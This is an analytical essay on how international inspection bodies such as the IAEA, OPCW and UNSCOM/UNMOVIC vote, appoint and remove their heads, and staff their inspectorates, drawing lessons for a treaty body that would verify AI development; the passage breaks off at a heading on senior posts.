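| Board resolution on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
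|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, censure | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| June 2025, finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025, demand for full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026, order to declare uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026, report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

For decisions like these, the IAEA's Statute requires only a majority of the members voting, and abstentions don't count as votes. In June 2025 only Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, so four votes in favour would have been enough if everyone else had abstained. But all five resolutions won the votes of more than half of the whole Board, so they would have passed even if every abstaining or absent member had voted against.

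The OPCW's council has a stricter rule, which requires two-thirds of all its members to approve a decision of substance, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Under that rule, the IAEA's 35-member board would need 24 votes. None of its resolutions on Iran reached 24, and the decision to report Iran to the Security Council would have failed by one vote.

A state that wants to avoid offending either side can abstain at the IAEA without protecting Iran, but abstaining at the OPCW would help the accused state. This matters for an AI body because many governments depend on both American and Chinese technology and would often prefer to abstain.

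Elections may also have changed the result slightly. The IAEA (2025) announced eleven newly elected Board members in September 2025. Six of them co-sponsored the September 2026 resolution, according to the UK government, and another, Niger, voted against it with Russia and China. One member did not vote because it was behind on its payments to the agency, according to the Associated Press (2026).

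### What the finding against Iran has achieved

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 vote, so it is almost impossible to separate the effects of the finding from those of the war. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency less than two weeks later. Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, replied that a national law could not create obligations for the IAEA. He spent the summer negotiating practical steps for resuming inspections. Iran formally cancelled the resulting agreement after the Board's November resolution.

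In June 2026 the director general told the Board that Iran had still not engaged with the agency on the questions in the comprehensive assessment (IAEA 2026). In September, after the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, Iran's president said the country would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Security Council met on the matter on 27 October without resolving it. In mid-November the secretariat told member states that it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany returned to the Board and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections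 resume*, 2026).

Iran, Russia and China argue that the referral "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". The objection has some merit, since one of the referral's sponsors was at war with Iran. But under the Statute the Board makes the finding, so a purely technical procedure would have to let the secretariat decide whether Iran was in breach. In 2018, OPCW member states moved toward giving their secretariat this kind of authority, and Russia opposed it.

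### Naming the attackers in Syria

Until 2018, an OPCW fact-finding mission could establish that chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. A separate investigation run jointly with the United Nations named those responsible until it ended in 2017, after Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.

Britain and its allies then took the question to a special session of all the OPCW's member states in June 2018. The members voted to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that this went beyond the convention and intruded on the Security Council's powers.

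The proposal had a better chance in the full conference than in the Executive Council. In the conference, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the states that vote, and abstentions don't count. In the Council, supporters would have needed 28 of the 41 members, however many abstained. A country that can't win in a small council may therefore do better in the full membership, if the treaty lets it go there. MIRI's draft two-power AI agreement has no such route, because only members of its council vote.

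The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which asks whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone carried out an attack. This is a lower standard than criminal courts use, and the team does not decide criminal guilt. In its first report, in April 2020, the team concluded that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. In later reports, it blamed Syrian government forces for the 2018 chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma.

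In 2024 the team found that the Islamic State group had carried out a mustard gas attack on Marea in 2015. This finding is useful evidence of impartiality, because the team had now blamed both the Syrian government and one of its enemies. The evidence is limited, though, because no powerful state was defending the Islamic State. Syria and Russia rejected the findings against Syrian forces.

The staff identified who had carried out the Ltamenah attacks, but governments still decided what to do about the findings. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used for the attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference suspended its right to vote and to sit on the council.

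An AI body could divide the work in the same way. Its staff could conclude that a national institute had hidden a test result, and its council could then decide whether to suspend the country's vote. Governments that wanted to protect an ally could still block the penalty, but only after the staff had named the institute.

Russia and Western governments have not been very consistent about who should make findings, and in each organisation both backed the procedure that suited them. Russia complained about politics at the IAEA, where states decide, and about overreach at the OPCW, where the staff now name attackers. Western governments supported the IAEA Board's role in the Iran case and the OPCW secretariat's role in Syria.

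### How many allies a suspected state needs

Voting rules matter even more before an inspection, because a council that blocks an inspection may never learn what the inspectors would have found. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a challenge inspection of another. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request, because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state to be inspected may take part in that decision.

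Blocking an inspection requires the votes of three-quarters of the OPCW council's 41 members, so a suspected state needs 31 other members to vote to block it. If both the accuser and the accused are on the council, 39 members are left to vote, and the inspection proceeds if at least nine of them abstain or vote against blocking it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996 but never in force, has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it, and the council has 96 hours to decide. Twenty-two members can therefore block an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or being absent. A suspected state that sits on the council needs only 21 others to do so.

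MIRI's two AI drafts also require the council to approve a challenge inspection.

| Inspection rule | If the council does nothing | Votes needed to change that | Other members a suspected state needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 against | 31, all voting to stop it |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | No inspection | 30 of 51 in favour | 21, who need only withhold their votes |
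| Fifteen-seat AI draft | No inspection | 8 of 15 in favour, if all vote | 7, if it may vote too |
| Two-power AI draft | No inspection | Both members in favour | None |

The middle two rows assume that the suspected state has a seat. The practical difference between the first two rules is larger than the numerical one, because it is much easier to persuade a government to do nothing than to persuade it to defend the suspected state in public.

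A treaty can also change the voting default partway through an inspection. Under the test ban treaty, inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, 26 of 51, vote to end it. The difficult first vote addressed some states' worries about frivolous requests, and the later rule gives inspectors some protection if council members change their minds after the inspection has started. An AI body could use the same arrangement for visits to data centres.

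The Security Council has used both kinds of default on Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. In September 2025 only four of its fifteen members did so, according to the UN's *10,001st Meeting*, and the sanctions came back. Russia and China could not veto their return because it didn't require a resolution. A year later, they blocked the renewal of the expert panel on those sanctions, which required one.

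A strong default does not help if no state requests an inspection. In the first quarter-century after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, no state asked for a challenge inspection. A state that requests one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and the accused state can respond with a request of its own. The three-quarters rule has therefore never been tested. An AI treaty could let the secretariat request inspections as well, so that no government had to act as the accuser.

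### Delegates as judges

The council of states at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) goes further and acts as a court. Its 36 elected members normally deal with matters like technical standards for airlines and airports, but Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, also has them decide legal disputes that member states can't settle by negotiation. A state can't vote on a dispute it is a party to, and the loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice or an arbitration tribunal.

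In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar brought a complaint against them to the ICAO Council. The four countries objected that the real dispute was about terrorism and interference in their affairs, which a council of aviation delegates had no authority to judge. In 2018 the Council rejected their objection in a secret ballot, without debating it or giving reasons.

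They appealed, partly on the ground that a court should not behave this way. The International Court of Justice ruled against them in July 2020. It held that the Council could hear the case even though the dispute had a wider political background. It also found it difficult to apply the idea of judicial propriety to the ICAO Council because, unlike judges, its members represent states and do not act independently in a personal capacity.

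The judges did not conclude that such a council was unfit to decide disputes. The Chicago Convention gave it that job, and the Court could examine the legal question itself on appeal. But they noted that they could better review future decisions if the Council gave its legal and factual reasons. The Qatari case never tested the Council's judgement on the facts, because the countries settled their dispute in January 2021.

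The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization decided the merits of a dispute for the first time in May 2025. In a case brought by Australia and the Netherlands, it found that Russia had broken the Chicago Convention over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Russia, which had lost its seat on the Council in 2022, appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025.

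An appeal to a court gives an accused state a remedy that does not depend on how many allies it has. If a council of states ruled that a country had wrongly cleared an AI model, a court could check whether the evidence supported the ruling, provided the council had to publish its reasons. The IAEA's Board has no such duty, although its resolution on Iran included some of its reasons. If the council never votes, an appeal is less useful to the country that complained, because the court has no decision to review.

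## How the head of an agency is chosen and removed

At the IAEA and the OPCW, the director-general is largely responsible for bringing cases to the council or court that judges them, and hires the staff, sends out the inspectors and signs the reports. The IAEA Board's 2025 finding against Iran, for instance, was based on the director-general's assessment. A government that can't persuade a majority of the Board's 35 governors may find it easier to put pressure on the one person who decides how a report describes the evidence.

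### The rules at the IAEA and the OPCW

The IAEA's Board appoints the director general for four years, with the General Conference's approval. The Statute sets no limit on the number of terms, as InDepthNews noted, but a director general who wants to stay needs the Board's support every four years. Directors general have tended to serve several terms. Sigvard Eklund led the agency from 1961 to 1981, Hans Blix until 1997 and Mohamed ElBaradei until 2009, according to NTI (2021), an American research group. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, died in 2019 during his third term. Article VII of the Statute, which covers the staff, has no procedure for removing a director general before the term ends.

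At the OPCW, the Executive Council recommends a candidate and the conference of all member states appoints the director-general, who can serve at most two four-year terms. In 2025 the council chose from eleven candidates, according to *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025), by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW. It agreed on Sabrina Dallafior Matter of Switzerland, whose first term runs until July 2030.

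The Chemical Weapons Convention has no removal procedure either. In 2002 the United States persuaded the conference to remove a director-general anyway.

### The campaign against José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in May 1997. Three years later the member states reappointed him by acclamation, a year early, to a second term due to end in May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the American representative to the OPCW gave Bustani a list of criticisms and asked him to resign.

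According to Bustani, the United States had already asked Brazil's government to give him another post and get him to resign. Under the convention, a director-general answers only to the OPCW's conference and council, so Brazil had no authority to recall him.

Bustani refused to resign. On 21 March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. The motion needed 28 votes but got 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the full conference, where abstentions don't count, and on 22 April it dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Britain and its allies also used a special session of the conference in 2018, over Syria.

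The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists how each country voted. Britain, Germany, Japan and India voted for removal, while Brazil, Russia, China, Iran, Mexico, Cuba and Belarus voted against. France abstained. The 48 votes for removal came from a third of the OPCW's 145 member states.

### What each side said

Mahley (2002), presenting the American case in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, accused Bustani of overspending in 2000, making arbitrary personnel decisions and treating the Executive Council with disdain. The OPCW had cut back its inspections for lack of money, although Mahley accepted that this was not entirely Bustani's fault.

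Mahley also read from a document that he said the United States had received on 5 April. It contained an offer to replace Bustani's Australian deputy with an American, "freely chosen by the United States", if the special session could be avoided. Bustani replied the next day that he knew nothing about the document and that nobody in the secretariat had prepared it. If he did make the offer, he was willing to bargain away the independence he was defending in public.

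Bustani's own explanation, in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), was that he had treated powerful states the same as other states. He had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country and had refused to give one member state copies of every inspection report. He had also tried to bring Iraq into the convention, which he considered part of his mandate to recruit every country.

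Iraqi membership could have led to OPCW inspections in Iraq while the United States was arguing that Iraqi weapons justified a war. According to one of his former deputies, John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, felt that Bustani "had to go", particularly because Bustani was trying to send inspectors to Baghdad. The Sun Journal reported the deputy's account years later.

The complaints about management may also have been sincere. Bustani cited a clean external audit for 2001, but an organisation can record its spending correctly and still budget badly. The strongest point in his favour is his offer to submit to an independent inquiry, which he said his critics rejected. An inquiry would have been an obvious way to prove the American charges if they were true.

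Money also gave other governments a practical reason to vote for removal, even if they doubted the charges. The American contribution for 2002 was €12 million, and the United States had paid only half of it by the vote. Bustani asked the delegates whether six million euros was too high a price for the OPCW's independence. Britain's government told Parliament that its priority was the convention's "long-term viability and effectiveness", and that Bustani had lost the confidence of many council members, according to Hansard (2002), the parliamentary record. The Arms Control Association reported that after the vote, an American official indicated that the United States would speed up payment of its arrears.

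### Judgment 2232

According to the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), its legal adviser had already concluded in March 2002 that the members could not remove a director-general mid-term. The day after the vote, Mahley took the opposite view in *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (2002), comparing the member states to shareholders and the director-general to a chief executive who "serves at their pleasure". But the OPCW also inspects those states, so its head is more like an auditor, whose audits would not be very reliable if the company could dismiss the auditor at any time.

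Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision and therefore outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003), holding that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the reasons for it are political.

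The judges also found the stated reasons for dismissing Bustani "extremely vague", because the conference's formal decision mentioned only a lack of confidence in him. They described the independence of international civil servants as "an essential guarantee" for the organisations they work for as well as for the civil servants themselves. A fixed term helps protect the head of an organisation, but not if the members can end it whenever they like. The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only if the accused could first defend himself before an independent and impartial body.

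The tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani his salary up to May 2005, minus what he had received on leaving. It also awarded him €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million, which he planned to give to an OPCW programme for developing countries. The cost of the unlawful dismissal therefore fell on the OPCW's members in general, including those that had opposed it.

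Bustani did not ask the tribunal for his job back. By the time of the judgment, Rogelio Pfirter had held the post for almost a year. Reinstatement could not have allowed Bustani to send inspectors to Baghdad before the war, because the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq four months earlier. The judges did not decide whether American pressure amounted to a misuse of authority, because they had already found the dismissal unlawful. They also did not decide whether Bustani had managed the OPCW badly.

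The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002), which the conference adopted for Pfirter, lets a director-general resign with six months' notice but includes no procedure for dismissal. The conference used the same terms, with periodic adjustments, when it appointed Dallafior director-general in 2025. The judgment suggests that members might have to pay damages if they dismissed her, but it could not stop them from voting to do so.

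### Winning another term

Governments rarely need to dismiss a director-general, because they can usually wait for the term to end and support someone else. The United States tried this with ElBaradei, who had contradicted its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion. It opposed a third term for him but could not find enough support, so it dropped its objection in 2005 and he served another four years.

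A single powerful government therefore can't always block a reappointment. But ElBaradei was already famous and had supporters around the world. A less prominent director general might have avoided the conflict by being more careful about what he said on Iraq, and nobody outside the agency would have known why he was being careful.

The contest to succeed ElBaradei was close. In March 2009 the Board voted on Amano, a Japanese diplomat, and Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa, but neither won, according to NTI. Amano won a later vote. That October, before he took office on 1 December, American diplomats reported in a cable that he had assured them he was on their side on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran. WikiLeaks later published the cable.

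The cable gives only the American side of a private conversation, and diplomats like to report success. Amano may also have told a major supporter what he thought it wanted to hear. His conduct in office only partly fits the assurance. In November 2011 he sent the Board an unusually detailed account of Iran's suspected work on nuclear weapons, which helped the United States argue for tougher sanctions. But for a year after the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, his agency kept reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. Those reports were awkward for Washington, although the United States had a different president by then.

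Amano may have followed the evidence both times. The cable suggests that, as a new director general, he felt he had to reassure a powerful member, but it is weaker evidence that he later did what that member wanted. Even so, his assurance about senior appointments is worrying, because those appointees would help decide what his reports contained.

### Running for another job

Even a director-general who doesn't need to be reappointed may want another job. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who succeeded Amano, has been running for UN Secretary-General while leading the IAEA. A candidate needs the Security Council's recommendation, which requires nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Before the formal vote, the Council holds straw polls in which each member can mark each candidate "encourage" or "discourage".

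Two permanent members discouraged Grossi in the sixth poll, on 16 October 2026 (Idiart, 2026, *Grossi mejoró, pero la carrera por la ONU sigue trabada*). In the ninth, on 20 November, he received three votes against, apparently all from permanent members (Reuters, 2026, *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll*). That day the American ambassador called for candidates without enough support to "step aside" (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*). After the tenth poll, on 30 November, *The Race for Secretary General is Narrowing* (Goldberg, 2026) described a contest emerging between two other candidates, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates. The Council had still not chosen anyone in early December.

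The ballots separate permanent from elected members but don't name countries, according to Al-Monitor's *Grynspan leads latest straw poll for UN chief* (2026), so the votes against Grossi may have had nothing to do with his work at the IAEA. He still had a conflict of interest, because the governments that could veto his candidacy also sat on the Board that received his reports on Iran, and they disagreed about what to do with those reports.

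This disagreement gives some protection against a biased report. A candidate who pleased the United States at the expense of Russia and China, or the other way round, would still face a veto. But the veto also gives every candidate a reason to avoid conclusions that might seriously annoy any of the five permanent members. Grossi did not obviously soften his reports, since the secretariat's warning about the Isfahan plant came only a few days before the ninth poll. Three of the five wanted pressure on Iran, though, and a report that criticised one of the five would have been a harder test of his independence.

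Article VII requires the director general to avoid any action that might reflect on his position, but it doesn't mention standing for another office. An AI monitoring body would probably face the same problem eventually, because anyone qualified to lead it would also be a plausible candidate for other senior posts.

### Which protections would have helped

A single, longer term, like that of judges on the European Court of Human Rights, would have spared ElBaradei the fight over his third term. It would not have protected Bustani, who was already in his second and last term. The United States could not threaten to oppose his reappointment, and waiting would have left him in office for another three years, so it sought his dismissal. An agency head who serves a single term therefore also needs strong protection against removal.

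Requiring a supermajority for removal can protect the head of an agency, but how much depends heavily on whether abstentions count. The table applies different voting rules to Bustani's case, assuming every government would have voted the same way under each.

| Rule for removal | Votes needed | Votes against Bustani | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all council members | 28 of 41 | 17 | He stays |
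| Two-thirds of conference members voting for or against | 37 of 55 | 48 | He goes |
| Majority of all member states | 73 of 145 | 48 | He stays |
| Two-thirds of all member states | 97 of 145 | 48 | He stays |

Even a simple majority of all the members would have protected Bustani better than the two-thirds rule the conference used. But a large enough coalition can still dismiss a director-general for an honest finding under any of these rules. To prevent this, a treaty could list the grounds for removal and require an independent panel to confirm that one applies before the members vote. If the charges were serious, the deputy could run the agency in the meantime. Bustani waited fifteen months for a ruling, and by then winning could bring him little except money.

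This protection would also require members to keep a mediocre manager until the end of the term. That seems tolerable if the term isn't too long, and a treaty could still list serious financial mismanagement as a ground for removal. Under such a treaty, the panel would have examined the American complaints about Bustani's budgets, much as he had proposed.

MIRI's draft treaties offer less protection than this. In the version with fifteen council seats, *Article III* lets two-thirds of the council recall the director-general without giving a reason or holding a hearing. The quorum is ten, so if the rule means two-thirds of those voting, seven members could be enough. The director-general also needs the council's votes to get a second four-year term. In the two-power draft, a dismissal needs the consent of both governments, which is no protection if they agree. Either draft could list grounds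 for dismissal and require a hearing without changing who sits on the council.

A director-general's ambitions for a later job are harder to regulate. A treaty could bar the director-general from standing for another international office while in post and for two or three years afterwards. Under this rule, Grossi would have had to leave the IAEA two or three years before becoming a candidate. The rule might discourage some able people from taking the job, although a generous pension would help. A milder rule would require the director-general to take leave during a campaign, but the deputy who signed the reports in the meantime would know that the director-general might soon return.

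No ban of this kind covers every job a government can offer. Bustani had spent 36 years in Brazil's foreign service, and a director-general with such a career will often expect to return to it. His government can then reward or punish him through his next posting, whatever the treaty says about instructions.

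## Who employs the inspectors

A seconded inspector works for an international organisation, but his government remains his employer and usually pays his salary. An inspector seconded from a defence ministry has much the same problem as a director-general who hopes to return to his country's foreign service, because his government will decide his next job. The United Nations staffed its first weapons inspections in Iraq mostly with seconded inspectors, and the United States used the inspections to gather intelligence for itself. The mission that replaced them in 1999 hired its own inspectors.

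### What enforces the ban on instructions

Article 100 of the UN Charter and Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention protect staff from government instructions much as Article VII of the IAEA Statute does.

An organisation can enforce this rule against its own employees. It can dismiss an inspector who takes orders from their own government, or decline to renew the contract. An employee who thinks the charge is a pretext can go to an administrative tribunal, as Bustani did. The rule is harder to enforce against governments, because none of the three articles sets a penalty for a state that pressures staff. Other member states would have to impose one, and some of them may be pressuring staff too.

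The rule is weakest for people on secondment. The organisation can send them home, but their government still controls their pay and promotion and can recall them at any time.

### UNSCOM's borrowed experts

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had its first team in Iraq within two months, although it had no regular budget and the UN employed few people who knew about nerve gas or missile engines.

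Governments lent UNSCOM its experts, many of them from national defence laboratories. The governments paid the experts' salaries and UNSCOM paid for their travel and a daily allowance, an arrangement ABACC also uses to borrow its inspectors. In 1998 UNSCOM's office had about 20 people on UN contracts and more than 40 on loan, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the mission that succeeded UNSCOM. By then UNSCOM had been receiving a share of Iraq's oil revenue for more than a year, so lack of money can't fully explain why it still borrowed most of its staff. Even its deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was on secondment from the US State Department, as he said in the Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000).

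Borrowing inspectors gave UNSCOM many countries' best people in the early years, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, though countries later tended to offer less experienced ones. But UNSCOM could not always get the same people back. Most took part in only one or two inspections, and newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites and Iraqi officials their predecessors already knew.

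UNSCOM also found it hard to show that people on loan from governments answered only to UNSCOM. Those governments often supplied equipment too, usually with their own people to operate it, so it was difficult for anyone else at UNSCOM to know exactly what the equipment did.

### What the United States listened to

In early 1999, reporters described two American eavesdropping operations. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first, which picked up coded radio messages between the Iraqi security services that were hiding weapons from inspectors. The US government confirmed that it had installed the equipment and said UNSCOM had requested it. American officials gave Duelfer and UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, the parts of the intercepted messages relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Press reports claimed that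 this information helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials described the extra intelligence as a by-product of the inspectors' work. The officials argued that Iraq alone was to blame, because the same units protected both the illegal weapons and Saddam Hussein.

The second operation is harder to excuse. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the operation used the video cameras UNSCOM had set up to watch distant factories and laboratories. From March 1996 the cameras sent pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM had not approved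 this and had no use for the messages.

The engineer in charge told UNSCOM so little about his work that he repeatedly clashed with its director of operations, an American air force colonel. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. Whatever its reasons, it could remove a senior UNSCOM official without asking UNSCOM. Gellman's sources also said that the CIA had told Duelfer, the deputy head, about the operation but had kept it from the two heads he served under, Rolf Ekeus and then Butler.

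The evidence for the second operation is weaker than for the first. Gellman relied on anonymous officials and documents about the classified operation, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny the story. Ekeus found it hard to believe, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM.

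In January 1999 a senior American official told reporters that the Americans at UNSCOM had worked only for UNSCOM while they were there, but that the government had debriefed them afterwards. Debriefing is less dramatic than a hidden antenna and doesn't require one, but it may matter more for other monitoring bodies. An inspector who goes back to a defence laboratory will naturally tell his employer what he saw, and may not think of it as spying.

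Iraq had been accusing UNSCOM of espionage for years while hiding weapons from it, and Gellman's report suggests both sides' complaints were true. Iraq expelled the American inspectors in November 1997 and ended all cooperation in October 1998, months before the newspapers published anything, so the disclosures didn't end the inspections. They did make it much harder for UNSCOM to return.

### How UNMOVIC hired its own staff

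In March 1999 a panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim advised the Security Council on how to restart inspections in Iraq. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The panel was therefore not hostile to inspectors, but it wanted the UN to employ them directly wherever possible. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999) called for limits on "gratis personnel", people whom governments lend at no cost, and cited existing UN policy that discouraged their use.

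In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff were to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter. According to the *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, allowed experts lent by governments at no cost to the UN only in special circumstances and with his express approval. In practice, governments lent a few specialists, such as medical and communications staff.

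The new mission changed much more than the contracts.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer of most inspectors | Their governments | The UN |
| Training before a mission | Usually a few days | Several weeks |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly UNMOVIC's own |
| Samples | Sometimes tested by one national laboratory, with none given to Iraq | Tested by at least two laboratories, with a portion given to Iraq |
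| Intelligence | Governments supplied it and also gained some | Governments could supply it but got none back |

In October 2002, a British minister answering a parliamentary question said that, as far as the government was aware, seven British nationals worked full-time for UNMOVIC, and that UNMOVIC had no obligation to tell Britain whom it hired (Hansard, 2002). Under UNSCOM's system, the British government would have paid most of them.

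UNMOVIC lost a lot of experience when it replaced UNSCOM. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and the rest had to apply for jobs like anyone else. Iraq did not let inspectors back in until November 2002, which gave UNMOVIC time to train people. By the end of February 2003 it had 75 professional staff of 30 nationalities at headquarters and more than 200 people in Iraq. Many came from a roster of trained specialists from over 50 countries, who received short UN contracts when UNMOVIC needed them.

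Experienced people were still scarce under UN contracts, because only a handful of countries had people who had made chemical or biological weapons in bulk. UNMOVIC had planned to rotate its staff between inspecting sites and analysing the results, but the two departments ended up competing for the same few experts.

Governments also kept some influence over UNMOVIC. Members of its advisory College of Commissioners served as individuals, but some still expressed national views. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that UNMOVIC was less independent than UNSCOM because the Security Council had a much larger role in managing it. Staff who take no instructions from their own governments may still work for an organisation that the most powerful governments supervise closely.

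### Which mission did better

UNSCOM found and destroyed far more. By 1999 it had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and 600 tonnes of chemical agents. It had accounted for 817 of the 819 longer-range missiles that Iraq had imported and uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq denied until 1995. Many of its borrowed experts were very good at their jobs, whatever else they were doing.

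UNMOVIC had less than four months in Iraq. It found a small number of empty chemical munitions but no stockpiles, and told the Security Council that many items remained unaccounted for. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, Blix reported on 7 March 2003 that his teams could inspect without notice all over the country. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no stockpiles either.

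UNMOVIC's caution about what it had not found therefore held up well. But it never certified that Iraq was free of banned weapons, and its independence did not persuade the governments that wanted war. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former IAEA inspector argues that the US and British governments ignored much of what inspectors had learned in Iraq.

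These results are weak evidence of whether UN employees make better inspectors than people on loan. UNSCOM arrived when Iraq still had large stocks to find, and it had destroyed most of them before UNMOVIC began work. UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's archives and kept perhaps a third of its experienced staff. It worked while an American army gathered nearby, which gave Iraq a strong reason to give inspectors access. UNMOVIC also wrote the fullest comparison of the two missions, so it was judging its own staffing policy.

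The comparison is more useful on spying. Secondment let the US government choose the technicians, supply their equipment and recall a colleague who got in their way. UNMOVIC's rules would have made all three harder, but a government could still have spied by recruiting someone who already had a UN contract. The absence of a similar scandal at UNMOVIC is only weak evidence that its rules worked, because the camera operation ran for years before a newspaper exposed it.

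A total ban on borrowed staff would still be a mistake, because an organisation sometimes needs a rare skill for a few months. The IAEA accepts cost-free experts, whose governments pay for them to work at the agency. The risk depends on the task. A borrowed chemist who helps to set up a laboratory learns little that her government could misuse, but one who assesses samples from a rival country could influence a finding. A monitoring body could distinguish between these cases by adopting UNMOVIC's requirement that the head approve each exception, especially if it also published the exceptions.

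### The OPCW's seven-year limit

Inspectors employed directly by an organisation can become dependent on it, and may avoid awkward conclusions when their contracts are due for renewal. The OPCW reduces this risk by limiting most professional staff to seven years of service. Nobody can reward an inspector near that limit with many more years in the job. But she will soon need a new job, and her government may be the most likely employer.

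The OPCW also loses a great deal of experience because of the limit. In 2023 it lost 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). They left at a bad time, because junior inspectors had had fewer chances to learn the work during the pandemic.

Any such rule makes some turnover unavoidable. If every inspector stayed for exactly seven years and start dates were evenly spread, one in seven would leave each year, and the average inspector would have three and a half years' experience. The OPCW has therefore made several exceptions.

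| Exception | Extra service | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rehired inspectors | Up to 3 years, after a break | 20% of inspector posts |
| Extended contracts | Up to 3 years, one year at a time | 10 staff members |
| Other rehired staff | Another 7 years, normally after a 3-year break | 20 posts |

If rehired inspectors filled a fifth of the posts and had an average of eight and a half years' experience, the overall average would rise to four and a half years. That is a useful gain, but the OPCW would have to rehire as many inspectors as the exception allows every year, and the member states want the exception used sparingly.

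The OPCW adopted the last exception in the table, which allows it to rehire former staff, only after a long argument. In 2023 some delegations objected that rehiring might further disadvantage under-represented regions (OPCW 2023). The worry is reasonable, because the countries that supplied most of the staff in the past also have the most former staff to rehire. In March 2025 the Executive Council agreed to a trial, which it will review in 2027.

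These exceptions also weaken the original protection a little. The director-general decides which posts are open to former staff, so a departing inspector who hopes to return has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Under the OPCW (2025) decision, a person can be rehired only once and can't then get an extension. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Which countries get the senior posts

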